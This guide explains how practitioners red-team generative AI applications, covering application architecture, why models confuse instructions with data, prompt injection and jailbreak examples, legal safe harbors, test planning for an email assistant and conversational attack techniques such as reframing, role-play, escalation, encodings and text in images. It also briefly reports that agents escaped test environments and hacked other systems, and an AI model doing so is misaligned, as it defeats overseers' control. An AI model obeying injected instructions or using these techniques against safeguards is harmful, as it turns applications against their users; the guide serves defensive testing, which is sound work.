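# Red-teaming generative AI applications: how practitioners test them and how findings are shared

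## What is attacked when an AI application is red-teamed

Red-teaming an AI application means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to learn how it can fail and how people could abuse it. The application is the whole product that a company builds around a language model, a program that writes by continuing the text it receives. Testers examine the whole product because they can tell little about the possible harm from the model alone. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same model can help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and that a failure matters far more in the second case.

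### Where the practice comes from and who does it

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, kept the colours for its Cold War simulations, in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security took up the idea in the 1970s, when government-sponsored "tiger teams" began breaking into shared computers to expose their weaknesses, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified systems. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, but few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Majumdar and colleagues think part of the original practice was lost, because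 military red teams questioned a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it, whereas AI companies mostly look for flaws in models they have already built.

People often confuse red-teaming with penetration testing, its nearest relative in ordinary computer security. Penetration testers look for exploitable weaknesses in an agreed set of systems, and the defenders usually know about the test in advance. A red team plays an adversary with a goal, such as copying the payroll, and may use any route its rules of engagement allow, including tricking employees. Often nobody warns the defenders, so the exercise also shows whether they notice the attack. The official US definition, in the *red team* entry from NIST, the national standards agency, is a group that emulates a potential adversary to improve an organisation's security.

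Unlike a conventional red team, which tries to gain access, an AI red team tries to get a system to act against its own constraints, according to *AI Red Teaming*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP. The tester may need only the text box that every customer has. The same attack can fail once and then work, since a model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Some tests involve no adversary, as when Microsoft's testers play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. "Red-teaming" in AI therefore includes much that a security specialist would call penetration testing, or simply testing.

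Some red-teamers are employees of the company that makes the product, and others are contractors. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who design or evaluate collections of attack prompts. Their professional background influenced whether they treated the job as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Outsiders also take part, including bounty hunters, who earn money for each flaw they report, and competition entrants, who attack a target set up by the organisers. *Prompt injection* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison's collected posts on the subject, describes an online contest in which 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and defeated every defence they faced.

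Hobbyists have attacked AI applications from the start, often without permission. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes a Twitter bot, released by a recruitment startup in September 2022, that replied to any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to repeat nonsense and disclose its instructions. Nobody had authorised them, so this was not strictly red-teaming, although a hired tester would have tried much the same things.

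### The parts of an application

A company might give its staff an assistant that reads the user's email, searches the company's documents and can send messages. The language model at its centre only takes in text and puts out text, so the assistant depends on the software around the model for everything else.

The software around the model places a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before the user's first message. The system prompt for the email assistant might explain who the assistant works for, which requests to refuse and when to search the mailbox. The developer adds retrieval so that the assistant can answer questions about material the model was not trained on, such as the company's travel policy. A search program finds the passages that best match the user's question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The developer can also give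 the assistant tools, which let it take actions such as searching the inbox or sending a message. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. An application in which the model chooses and carries out actions this way is called an agent.

Filters inspect what goes into the model or comes out of it. Some follow fixed rules, such as blocking anything that looks like a card number, while others are models that judge whether a text is harmful. The interface, the screen on which the user types and reads, also deserves testing, because if it turns web addresses into clickable links, a manipulated answer can lead the user to a malicious site.

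Most of an AI application is ordinary software with ordinary weaknesses. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test should cover all of it, because attackers go for the weakest part, whether that is a model or a database. The paper cites a review of published work which suggests that testers have been slower than attackers to recognise this. None of the 69 papers on conventional red teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none of those reported scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software. A split this clear is unlikely to be due to chance, although publications are an imperfect guide to what teams do in practice.

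Sinha and colleagues also set out the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own bounty programmes and its own centres for handling reported flaws, and that treating it as cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing fast. Even if separate institutions are justified, this is a weak argument for testing the parts separately, because components that are each safe alone can be vulnerable in combination. Suitable controls can also make a secure system out of insecure components, which matters to anyone designing a defence.

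### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Software joins the system prompt, the user's question, a retrieved policy and a stranger's email into a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a model handles text, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers add role tags to mark which text comes from the system, the user or a tool. Companies also train their models to rank these sources, so that the system prompt takes priority over the user, and a tool's output is treated as information rather than as instructions. But the model learns this ranking from training, and nothing in its architecture enforces it.

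Security specialists tend to compare the problem with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the site's database runs it. Programmers fix that flaw by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped that model makers would offer a similar fix. By April 2023 he had added a note to his post saying that this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

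The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since taken the same position. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, warns that comparing the two misleads people into waiting for a fix that may never come. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C argues that confusion is inherent in language models and that designers can only limit how often it happens and how much damage it does.

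Until recently, researchers had to infer the cause of this confusion from models' outputs. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) instead examines the internal activity of a model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag it was reading. Because the words were identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning, the working notes that some models write before they answer. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation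 tagged as the user's words. The role that the classifier detected in the model's internal activity therefore depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on its tag.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where Ye and colleagues measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. A further experiment makes it unlikely that something other than confusion explains this correlation. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, and when they reworded it to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The phrasing of an attack can therefore decide whether it works, and if one wording fails, that gives a tester little evidence that another will.

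### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. In a mild example from 2022, Google offered a chat with its LaMDA model that was supposed to stay on the topic of dogs. One user, quoted by Willison, found that it would discuss something else if asked to add a remark about dogs at the end.

Prompt injection is text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the user types that text. Willison's original example, taken from Riley Goodside's experiments, was a translation service whose prompt was one line of instructions followed by the user's text. Goodside entered a sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and output a taunt, and it did so instead of translating the sentence. Longer instructions warning the model that the text might try to trick it did not help.

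In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the application reads, and the person using it may never see them. This can happen by accident. A developer built a chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of Willison's programs, and when he or she asked it for the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil. The chatbot's search always returned the closest match, however poor, and had fetched a page containing a sample command that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil. An attacker plants such instructions on purpose. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The paper that established the term, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), demonstrated such attacks on real products, including the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing search engine.

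People use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" differently, so a tester should check what a client or vendor means by them. Willison reserves "prompt injection" for cases in which an application joins trusted and untrusted text, and "jailbreaking" for attacks on the model's own safety training. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP's list of the top risks and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, both class jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. The categories overlap. If Google's instruction to stick to dogs was part of a system prompt, the user who persuaded LaMDA to ignore it also performed a direct injection, and Willison filed the episode under that heading.

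The distinction between jailbreaks and indirect injections is still worth keeping, because the victims and the defences differ. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually gets an embarrassing or forbidden answer that they asked for, whereas an indirect injection turns the application against a user who did nothing wrong. A filter trained to detect jailbreaks by flagging requests for dangerous content may miss an email that politely asks for the latest sales figures.

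### Where an outsider's text can enter the email assistant

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant what a supplier wants and whether company policy allows it. The request passes through these steps:

1. The interface hands the question to the assistant's software, which puts the system prompt in front of it. So far only the developer and the employee have written anything. An outsider's text enters here only if the employee pastes it in, or if the outsider has got hold of an account.
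2. The model asks for the supplier's recent emails, and the email tool adds them to the input. **An outsider's text enters here.** Anyone who knows the employee's address can write to it, and a message can contain text in the colour of its background, which the model reads and the employee does not see.
3. Retrieval adds passages from the company's documents. **An outsider's text can enter here too.** A document store that looks internal may well hold CVs, contracts drafted by suppliers and complaints from customers.
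4. The model reads the whole sequence and writes either an answer or a request for another tool. An instruction planted at step 2 or 3 takes effect now.
5. Filters check the result. The software then shows the answer to the employee or, if the model has asked for it, sends a message from the employee's account.

The steps repeat whenever the model calls a tool, and what it has read normally stays in its input for the rest of the conversation, so a planted instruction can take effect several requests later. The possible harm also depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that could only read email might give its user a false summary, but this one can look up a confidential document at step 3 and post it to a stranger at step 5, using permissions that the employee legitimately holds. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the same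 tools.

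## Planning the test: permission, threat model and coverage

Testers need permission before they try to make the email assistant leak a document, because doing so without permission may be a crime. Employees and contractors can usually get written permission from the company that runs the assistant. Outsiders who test other companies' products are in a weaker position, and even a hired team's client may not own every part of the target.

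### The legal position of testers

In the United States the main risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access its owner allows. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids bypassing the technical protections on copyrighted works, including software. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that both laws can deter outside research, but much of their complaint is about the companies' own terms of service. Leading AI companies' terms prohibited research into the safety of their products, and researchers who ignored them risked a ban. Unlike most of the web, an AI service usually shows its output only to account holders, so a company can end an outsider's research by closing their account.

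In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the study behind Klyman and colleagues' memo, reports that none of seven leading developers offered outsiders comprehensive protection and that companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws.

The Justice Department removed part of the risk in 2022 by announcing that it would no longer bring charges under the anti-hacking law over good-faith security research. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher under the same law. It is also unclear what counts as "security research". Someone who shows that a bank's chatbot gives worse advice to customers with foreign names has found a serious flaw, but not a security flaw. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations,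 pressed the department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

Security researchers also had an exemption from Section 1201, and in 2024 the US Copyright Office considered a request for a similar one for research on the bias, trustworthiness and safety of AI. Klyman and colleagues supported it, as did Senator Mark Warner and the section of the Justice Department that prosecutes computer crime. The Librarian of Congress, who decides such requests on the Office's advice, turned it down that October. The Office accepted that the research mattered, but concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption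 would not change. Testers probably lost less from this than it seems, since Klyman and colleagues had already conceded that an exemption alone would not be enough because the anti-hacking law would still apply.

### What a safe harbor covers

Because the law is unsettled, testers rely largely on safe harbors, in which an organisation promises not to take legal action against good-faith testers who keep to its rules. HackerOne (2026) published one for AI research on 20 January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, which matters because the anti-hacking law depends on whether the owner allowed the access. The organisation also agrees to refrain from legal action, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

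The AI safe harbor covers tests that the older security version did not clearly cover, such as probing for unintended outputs or bypassing a model's safety training. HackerOne also advises that an organisation should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and that it may not withdraw protection retroactively. Without the second condition, the safe harbor would give testers little protection, since a company is most likely to want to withdraw it after an embarrassing discovery.

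HackerOne's AI safe harbor has considerable gaps. Companies have to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne switches on its older safe harbor by default for new programmes. Adopting the AI version does not widen the range of products a bounty programme covers. It also applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, which is a serious limit for applications because many companies rent their model from someone else.

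The company with the email assistant can authorise attacks on its own system prompt, filters and tools, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the model's maker, whose terms may forbid the prompts that the testers plan to send. If they send those prompts, the maker could close the account that the whole company's assistant depends on. It makes sense to ask the maker for written permission and to run the tests from a separate account.

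GitHub, which hosts software projects, has more detailed rules on third parties. It may pass the substance of a researcher's report to another affected company, but only after it has told the researcher and the company has committed not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. Testers can also compare a vendor's promise with the standard template that many disclosure programmes use. Under that template, the organisation authorises research under anti-hacking law, waives the ban on bypassing protections, and waives its own terms of service for the duration of the test. A statement that omits one of these leaves the tester at legal risk on that point.

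New state laws may not improve matters. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, found that ten US state bills on the most advanced AI regulate developers rather than researchers, and that none contains a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research. Michigan's bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model conducts or assists. A developer with that duty could well block any customer who seems to be preparing an attack, and red-teamers who use a model to write test prompts will often seem to be doing so.

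### Describing an attack

Once they have permission, testers need a consistent way to write down what they intend to try. Microsoft's AI red team describes each attack under five headings:

- The system is the whole model or application under test.
- The actor is the person whom the testers imitate. This may be a criminal or an ordinary user.
- The tactics and techniques are the stages of the attack, such as gathering information about the target, and the methods used at each stage, such as a jailbreak. The team also records the procedure, meaning the exact steps that someone else would need to repeat the attack.
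- The weakness is whatever makes the attack possible.
- The impact is the harm that follows.

For the email assistant, the system would include the mailbox tool, the document search and the ability to send messages. The actor might be a stranger who knows one employee's address. The stranger emails the employee an indirect prompt injection, waits for the employee to ask the assistant about recent messages, and receives a confidential price list in reply. The weakness is that the assistant can send mail without the employee's approval after reading text from a stranger. The impact is the leak of the price list.

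Separating the weakness from the technique helps developers fix the problem. If testers report only that a hidden instruction worked, the developers may try to block that instruction, and the attacker will write another. They can address the weakness itself by requiring approval before the assistant sends anything. One technique can also expose several weaknesses. In this example, the search tool also returned a price list unrelated to the employee's question, and the developers could fix that separately.

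Including the ordinary user as an actor also extends the test to accidental leaks. An employee who asks the assistant to "send the supplier the latest figures" may cause the same leak as the stranger without any attack, and a plan that listed only criminals would miss this.

### Working backwards from the harm

The scheme puts impact last, but Microsoft's team advises planners to start there. They should first work out what harm the application could do, given its abilities and setting, and then how someone could cause it. A team that starts with a list of attacks tends to show that the attacks work, whether or not they would harm anyone. Getting the email assistant to write a rude poem takes very little skill, and for most companies it would matter far less than altered bank details for a supplier in a summary that the finance department trusts.

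The team bases this advice on more than 80 operations it had carried out on over 100 products by October 2024. All of that experience comes from one company, and the team doesn't compare its approach with other ways of planning tests. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) recommends much the same order. In the sixth of its 15 steps, testers develop risk scenarios, which includes deciding what information needs protection. They develop the attacks in the seventh. Agreement between a company and a government body suggests that practitioners find this order workable, but it doesn't show that the order helps them find more flaws.

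The Japanese guide also gives a good reason not to follow the rule too strictly. Some weaknesses, such as a leak of details about the system's inner workings, cause no immediate damage but help an attacker prepare the next step. A team that pursued only the harms on its list could dismiss such a leak as trivial. It could also miss harms that nobody anticipated, and finding those was part of the purpose of military red-teaming. The obvious remedy is to schedule some time for testers to explore without a target.

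Planners can also save time by skipping attacks that only work on more capable models. For example, an attacker can disguise a request using an encoding such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models can often decode this text, but a small model may not be able to. Microsoft's team considers it a waste of resources to test such a model with encoded requests. Larger models also tend to follow instructions better, which makes them more useful but also more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

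This advice dates from when models were weaker, and planners can rule out fewer attacks today. It also needs care when an application contains more than one model. The filter that screens incoming text is often a small, cheap model, while the main model is large. If only the main model can read a disguised request, the attack should be a high priority, because the filter will let it through. Testers can check for this by giving each model a harmless message in the same encoding and seeing which of them can explain it.

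### OWASP's eight phases and four layers

Microsoft's scheme helps to describe and choose attacks, but it doesn't tell a team how to organise the work. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released on 20 October, sets out a method in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described what each phase involves when the draft was open for comment in July:

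1. Planning: the team sets objectives, finds people with the right mix of skills and agrees the rules of engagement.
2. Reconnaissance: testers gather information about the target's design and defences. They might, for instance, infer which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
3. Attack surface mapping: they chart every point at which someone can reach or influence the system, including the boundaries between trusted and untrusted material. They then match known kinds of attack to the map, which gives them a test plan.
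4. Exploitation: they carry out the attacks, from prompt injection to poisoned documents and instructions hidden in images.
5. Persistence: they find out whether a compromise can outlast the conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether they can push the system into actions that it should not be able to take.
6. Impact assessment: they establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is on a consistent scale.
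7. Reporting: they score the results in a way that others can reproduce, and explain them to executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. Remediation: they supply a means of detecting each confirmed attack and add the attack to the tests that developers run when they change the software.

For the known kinds of attack in the third phase, many teams will start with OWASP's Top 10 list of risks. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition in September.

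OWASP's earlier *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the subject differently, with a four-part plan in which each part covers a layer of the application. Under "model", testers look for bias, toxic output and ways round the defences the model acquired in training, and they check where the model came from. Under "implementation", they attack the protections the developer added, such as rules in the system prompt and filters, and try to poison the documents used for retrieval. "System" covers the ordinary software, the supply chain and how the model interacts with other components. "Runtime" covers what happens in use, when people rely too heavily on an answer or a business process acts on bad output.

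| | 2025 guide | 2026 manual |
|---|---|---|
| What it divides | The application, into four layers | The work, into eight phases |
| Main use in planning | Checking that no layer goes untested | Deciding what to do next |
| Likely mistake if used alone | Testing each layer separately and missing attacks that cross several | Completing every phase on the model and neglecting the rest |

A planner can therefore use the manual's phases together with the guide's layers. In the persistence phase, for example, a tester at the implementation layer could delete a poisoned document and check whether the search tool still returns its text from an old index. At the runtime layer, the tester might look for a false payment deadline that the assistant has already copied into someone's calendar.

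Part of the manual's sequence already appears in OWASP's 2025 guide, which lists steps from choosing the application, through threat modelling and reconnaissance, to reporting. The bigger change comes at the end, where, in NeuralTrust's account, the red team hands over a way to detect each successful attack. The 2025 guide leaves repairs mostly to the defenders, although it tells teams to test again afterwards. Developing the detection adds to the cost of a test, and a company that hires outside testers should settle in the contract who will do this work.

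OWASP recommends starting with applications that handle sensitive data or guide important decisions, and looking at what each one can do. It adds that internal applications "might be less risky" than public ones. That is doubtful for the email assistant, because anyone can send it text even though only employees can log in.

The guide also recommends technical reconnaissance, such as finding out how many layers the model's neural network has. Few testers of an application would get much from that number, even if the model's maker disclosed it. A list of the assistant's tools and the permissions attached to each would be more useful. In OWASP's own example, attacks on Microsoft's Copilot shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024 mostly exploited weak search permissions, not flaws in the model.

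The guide's advice on how much the testers should know at the start is more helpful. In a black-box test, they get only what an ordinary user or outsider would have. In a grey-box test, they also get some inside information, such as the system prompt. An assumed-breach test assumes that the attacker has already got past the first defence. OWASP suggests that grey-box and assumed-breach tests may be more valuable when an application is deeply involved in a company's business. In an assumed-breach test of the email assistant, the testers would skip the search for a persuasive hidden instruction. They would give the assistant's tools the commands that an attacker would want the model to issue, and see what the surrounding software allowed. Since no known defence stops every prompt injection, this is often a quicker way to learn how much harm a successful one would do.

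### A one-page plan for the email assistant

The company might put the following on one page and have the assistant's owner sign it before anyone sends a prompt. The numbers are examples, and real ones would depend on the budget.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Target | A copy of the assistant with the same model, system prompt, filters and tools as the live version, but with invented mailboxes and documents |
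| Permission | Signed by the assistant's owner and the head of security; written consent from the model's maker; a separate account for the tests |
| Actors | A stranger who knows an employee's address; a supplier whose documents the company stores; an employee curious about colleagues' pay; an employee who makes an honest but vague request |
| Entry points | The employee's own request; text that the employee pastes in; incoming email and its attachments; documents that the search tool finds |
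| Unacceptable outcomes | Confidential text reaches someone not entitled to it; a message leaves an employee's account without the employee's approval; an employee makes a payment or signs a contract because of a false answer |
| Minimum coverage | Every pairing of entry point and outcome, with five different approaches to each and ten runs of each approach; a direct check of every filter, tool and permission setting; two days of free exploration |
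| Stop conditions | Real personal data appears; a message goes to a real address; the assistant reaches a system outside the target; testers cannot undo a change; there are signs of a real intruder; the model's maker objects |
| Not tested | The model's training data and general knowledge; the email provider's own servers; floods of traffic meant to take the service down; deception of employees by telephone; languages that the company does not use |

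The plan measures coverage by routes to harm rather than by prompts, because a team could send 10,000 prompts through the chat window and learn nothing about incoming email. Four entry points and three outcomes give 12 pairings, so trying five approaches to each and running every approach ten times takes a minimum of 600 runs. The approaches should be distinct ideas, such as a false claim of authority or text that imitates the model's own reasoning, because small changes to one idea may all fail for the same reason. An attack that works one time in ten still has about a 35% chance of failing in all ten runs (0.9^10). The minimum is therefore enough to show that the team tested every route, but too small to support a claim that a route is safe.

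The direct checks don't require persuading the model. To test the search tool's permissions, for instance, a tester can log in as a junior employee and request the salary file directly through the tool. If the tool returns it, the company has a serious problem even if the model behaves well. These checks take little effort and give the same result every time, so it makes sense to do them first.

Using a copy keeps real correspondence out of the test, but the copy can differ from the live product in important ways, especially if somebody has switched off a filter to make testing easier. The team should compare the settings of the two before it begins and again when it finishes. It can also put a unique phrase in each of a few of the invented documents. If one of those phrases turns up in a stranger's inbox, it proves the leak without exposing anything confidential. Anthropic, an AI company,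 takes a similar approach in its terms for outside researchers. CyberScoop reports that the terms allow only the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, and rule out copying or deleting data.

Stop conditions deserve more attention for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can do damage itself during a test. Klyman and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety testing creates no additional risk, since hostile governments would find the same flaws anyway. This is a fair argument about knowledge of flaws, but it doesn't cover damage done by the agent. By autumn 2026, AI companies' agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and legal experts over whether to hold the companies liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, through the Federal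 Trade Commission's rules or by a new law. Existing law fits such cases poorly because, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, it assumes that a human intended the break-in.

A red team should not rely on that uncertainty for protection. The assistant's owner can authorise an attack on the assistant, but not on a stranger's server that the assistant contacts during the test. The safest arrangement is to block the copy's outgoing connections except to a short list of test addresses, so that the test does not depend on stop conditions alone. The plan should also name the person who can halt the test and a deputy, with their phone numbers. Under the Japanese guide, teams confirm this chain of contact before they develop any attacks. When a stop condition occurs, the testers stop all automated runs, keep the logs and call that person, even if they think the event is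 harmless.

Without a list of what the team will not test, a manager who sees no findings about the email provider may assume that its servers were tested and passed. The list should give a reason for each exclusion and, where possible, name someone else who is responsible for that part. For example, the company cannot inspect the training data of a model it rents, so it has to ask what checks the maker carried out. Other exclusions are choices about money or time, and the owner may want to reconsider them. If the company opens an office in Brazil, Portuguese should move from the last row of the plan to the row on minimum coverage.

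## Probing the application by hand

Once the owner has signed the plan, a tester can open the copy of the email assistant and start typing prompts. Testing by hand is slow, partly because small changes in wording can alter the output, as Microsoft (2024) noted when it released a tool to automate some of the work. It is still a good way to learn how an application behaves and which attacks deserve a larger test.

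### A manual session

The tester begins by using the assistant as an employee would, asking it to summarise messages, find documents and draft replies. This shows what a normal answer looks like and when the assistant asks for approval before sending something. It can also reveal harm from ordinary use, which Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* warns about. To check an image generator for gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues requested everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

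Next, the tester makes some requests that the assistant should refuse and examines the refusals. If the wording is identical every time, a filter or fixed rule probably produced it, because a model tends to vary its phrasing and mention details of the request. An answer that starts to appear and then vanishes suggests a filter on the output. The style of a refusal is only weak evidence of which company made the model, because a system prompt can dictate it. Partial refusals also matter because they can disclose information, as when an assistant declines to send a price list but confirms that one exists. OWASP describes compliance as a spectrum and the tester's task as finding where on it the model gives way.

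The tester then forms a hypothesis and checks it by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the assistant refuses to send a price list to an outside address, and the tester suspects that the word "confidential" at the top of the document triggered the refusal, rather than the prices. The results below are invented.

| Attempt | Document that the employee asks the assistant to send | Result in five runs |
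|---|---|---|
| 1 | The price list, marked "confidential" | Refused five times |
| 2 | The same price list without the mark | Sent four times |
| 3 | A lunch menu, marked "confidential" | Refused five times |

The refusal seems to depend on the mark, so unmarked sensitive documents are poorly protected. If the tester had changed the mark, the contents and the address at once, a different result would have been much harder to explain.

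Each run should start in a new conversation, because earlier messages stay in the model's input. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack language models, and one complained of being unable to return a story to its original subject once the model had added werewolves. It also helps to use a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

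The tester logs every attempt, including the failures. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a log designed for beginners to use. The 20 testers had studied at South Korean universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans look down on. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express that prejudice. For each attempt, they recorded the model, the stereotype, a rating of the harm with their reasons, and the whole conversation, with the decisive passage marked. They could also rate an attempt as too ambiguous to judge. Of 82 attempts, they counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. Without the ambiguous option, the success rate could have been anywhere from 63% to 80%.

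For an application, testers also need to log the versions of the model, system prompt and filters, the temperature, which tools were on, the account, the time, and what they changed since the previous attempt. The time matters because the provider of a hosted model may update it without telling customers.

### What people who attack language models report

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no such log, though many thought they should. One had "notes and notes and notes, documents, and kind of a jumbled mess". The interviews were in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, when companies had hardly any formal red teams for language models. The interviewees included researchers, software engineers, artists and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

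Most of the practitioners attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and a single attack usually took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Some acted out of concern, including one who wanted to show the public that the head of OpenAI did not have the technology under control. Others hoped the work would get them a job, or enjoyed the attention their results brought online. Several doubted that offensive language, which the press wrote about most, was the most serious danger. The harms they raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of breaking into any system that takes instructions in ordinary language.

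Inie and colleagues sorted red-teamers' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, in five groups. Some people changed the language of the request, for instance by writing it as code. Others used persuasion, invented worlds with different rules, or turned the request into fiction. The last group consists of tricks such as regenerating an answer until the model complies, or asking the model how to improve a prompt. Few people worked systematically, but one described a grid with attributes such as race, gender and age along one side and methods of attack along the other. Filling in the grid shows where a model is weakest, and a team could make a similar grid using an application's entry points.

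The study is a good source of ideas for tests, but it can't show which work best. The researchers looked for people prominent in online discussions and asked them to suggest others, so they reached a small circle of people who shared their tricks openly, and criminals would not have volunteered. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part. One interviewee later helped analyse the interviews and became a co-author. Simon Willison and Riley Goodside were also interviewed, so the study doesn't independently confirm what they had already written about prompt injection. Many of the techniques had stopped working on popular models by the time the paper appeared. The researchers expected the broader strategies to last longer, and the main kinds of conversational attack that testers use today are still recognisable from their list.

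### The main kinds of conversational attack

The easiest attack to try is reframing the request. The tester asks for the same information as a poem, a translation, a forum post or a hypothetical case. If the model refuses the plain request but answers the reframed one, its training or filters are reacting to the form of the request rather than to what the answer would let someone do. Reframing is most worth trying where the application has a legitimate use close to the forbidden one. For example, an assistant that helps managers draft budgets has good reasons to discuss salaries in general, and a tester should find out whether it will reveal a real one.

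In role-play, the tester gives the model a character or claims to be someone with authority. This tests whether the model still follows its rules when writing in another voice, and whether a user can replace the role that the system prompt assigned. Role-play suits applications with a persona, such as a tutor or a companion, and any assistant that treats managers differently from other staff. It was the most common approach in Kim and colleagues' study. Testers who found a scenario that worked often kept it and changed the characters, from a job interviewer to a partner on a blind date. Their results need careful interpretation, because a model that writes a bigot's lines on request has shown less bias than one that belittles a graduate when asked a neutral question.

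Gradual escalation spreads the request over many messages. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees wanted a model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips, and began by asking how to make more of them, then a thousand tons, then a million. Escalation tests whether the safeguards cover the whole conversation or only the latest message. It is slow and hard to repeat exactly, so it makes sense to save it for requests that have failed in a single message, and for applications that hold long conversations or remember past ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, every attempt to intensify a conversation succeeded, compared with 26 of 37 role-plays. But the testers judged their own successes, and may have pressed on mainly in conversations that were already succeeding.

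Testers use unusual encodings and languages to check whether the safeguards cover everything the model can read. These are most useful against an application with a small filter in front of a large model (see the discussion of planning). Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, yet Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three are widely written languages, so the result is weak evidence about rarer ones. The plan for the email assistant excludes languages the company does not use. That is reasonable for checking how well the assistant serves employees, but strangers can email employees in any language, so the owner should allow a few attempts in an excluded one.

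Testers can put text inside an image to check whether a model's safety training on typed text extends to text in pictures. The test is worth running on any application that accepts photographs, screenshots or scanned documents, especially if its filters read only text. An email assistant would often receive such an image as an attachment from a stranger, and testing that route calls for the procedures for indirect injection.

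### How far simple attacks go

In their best-known example, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written prompt and answers in text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture. The testers needed no special software and no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

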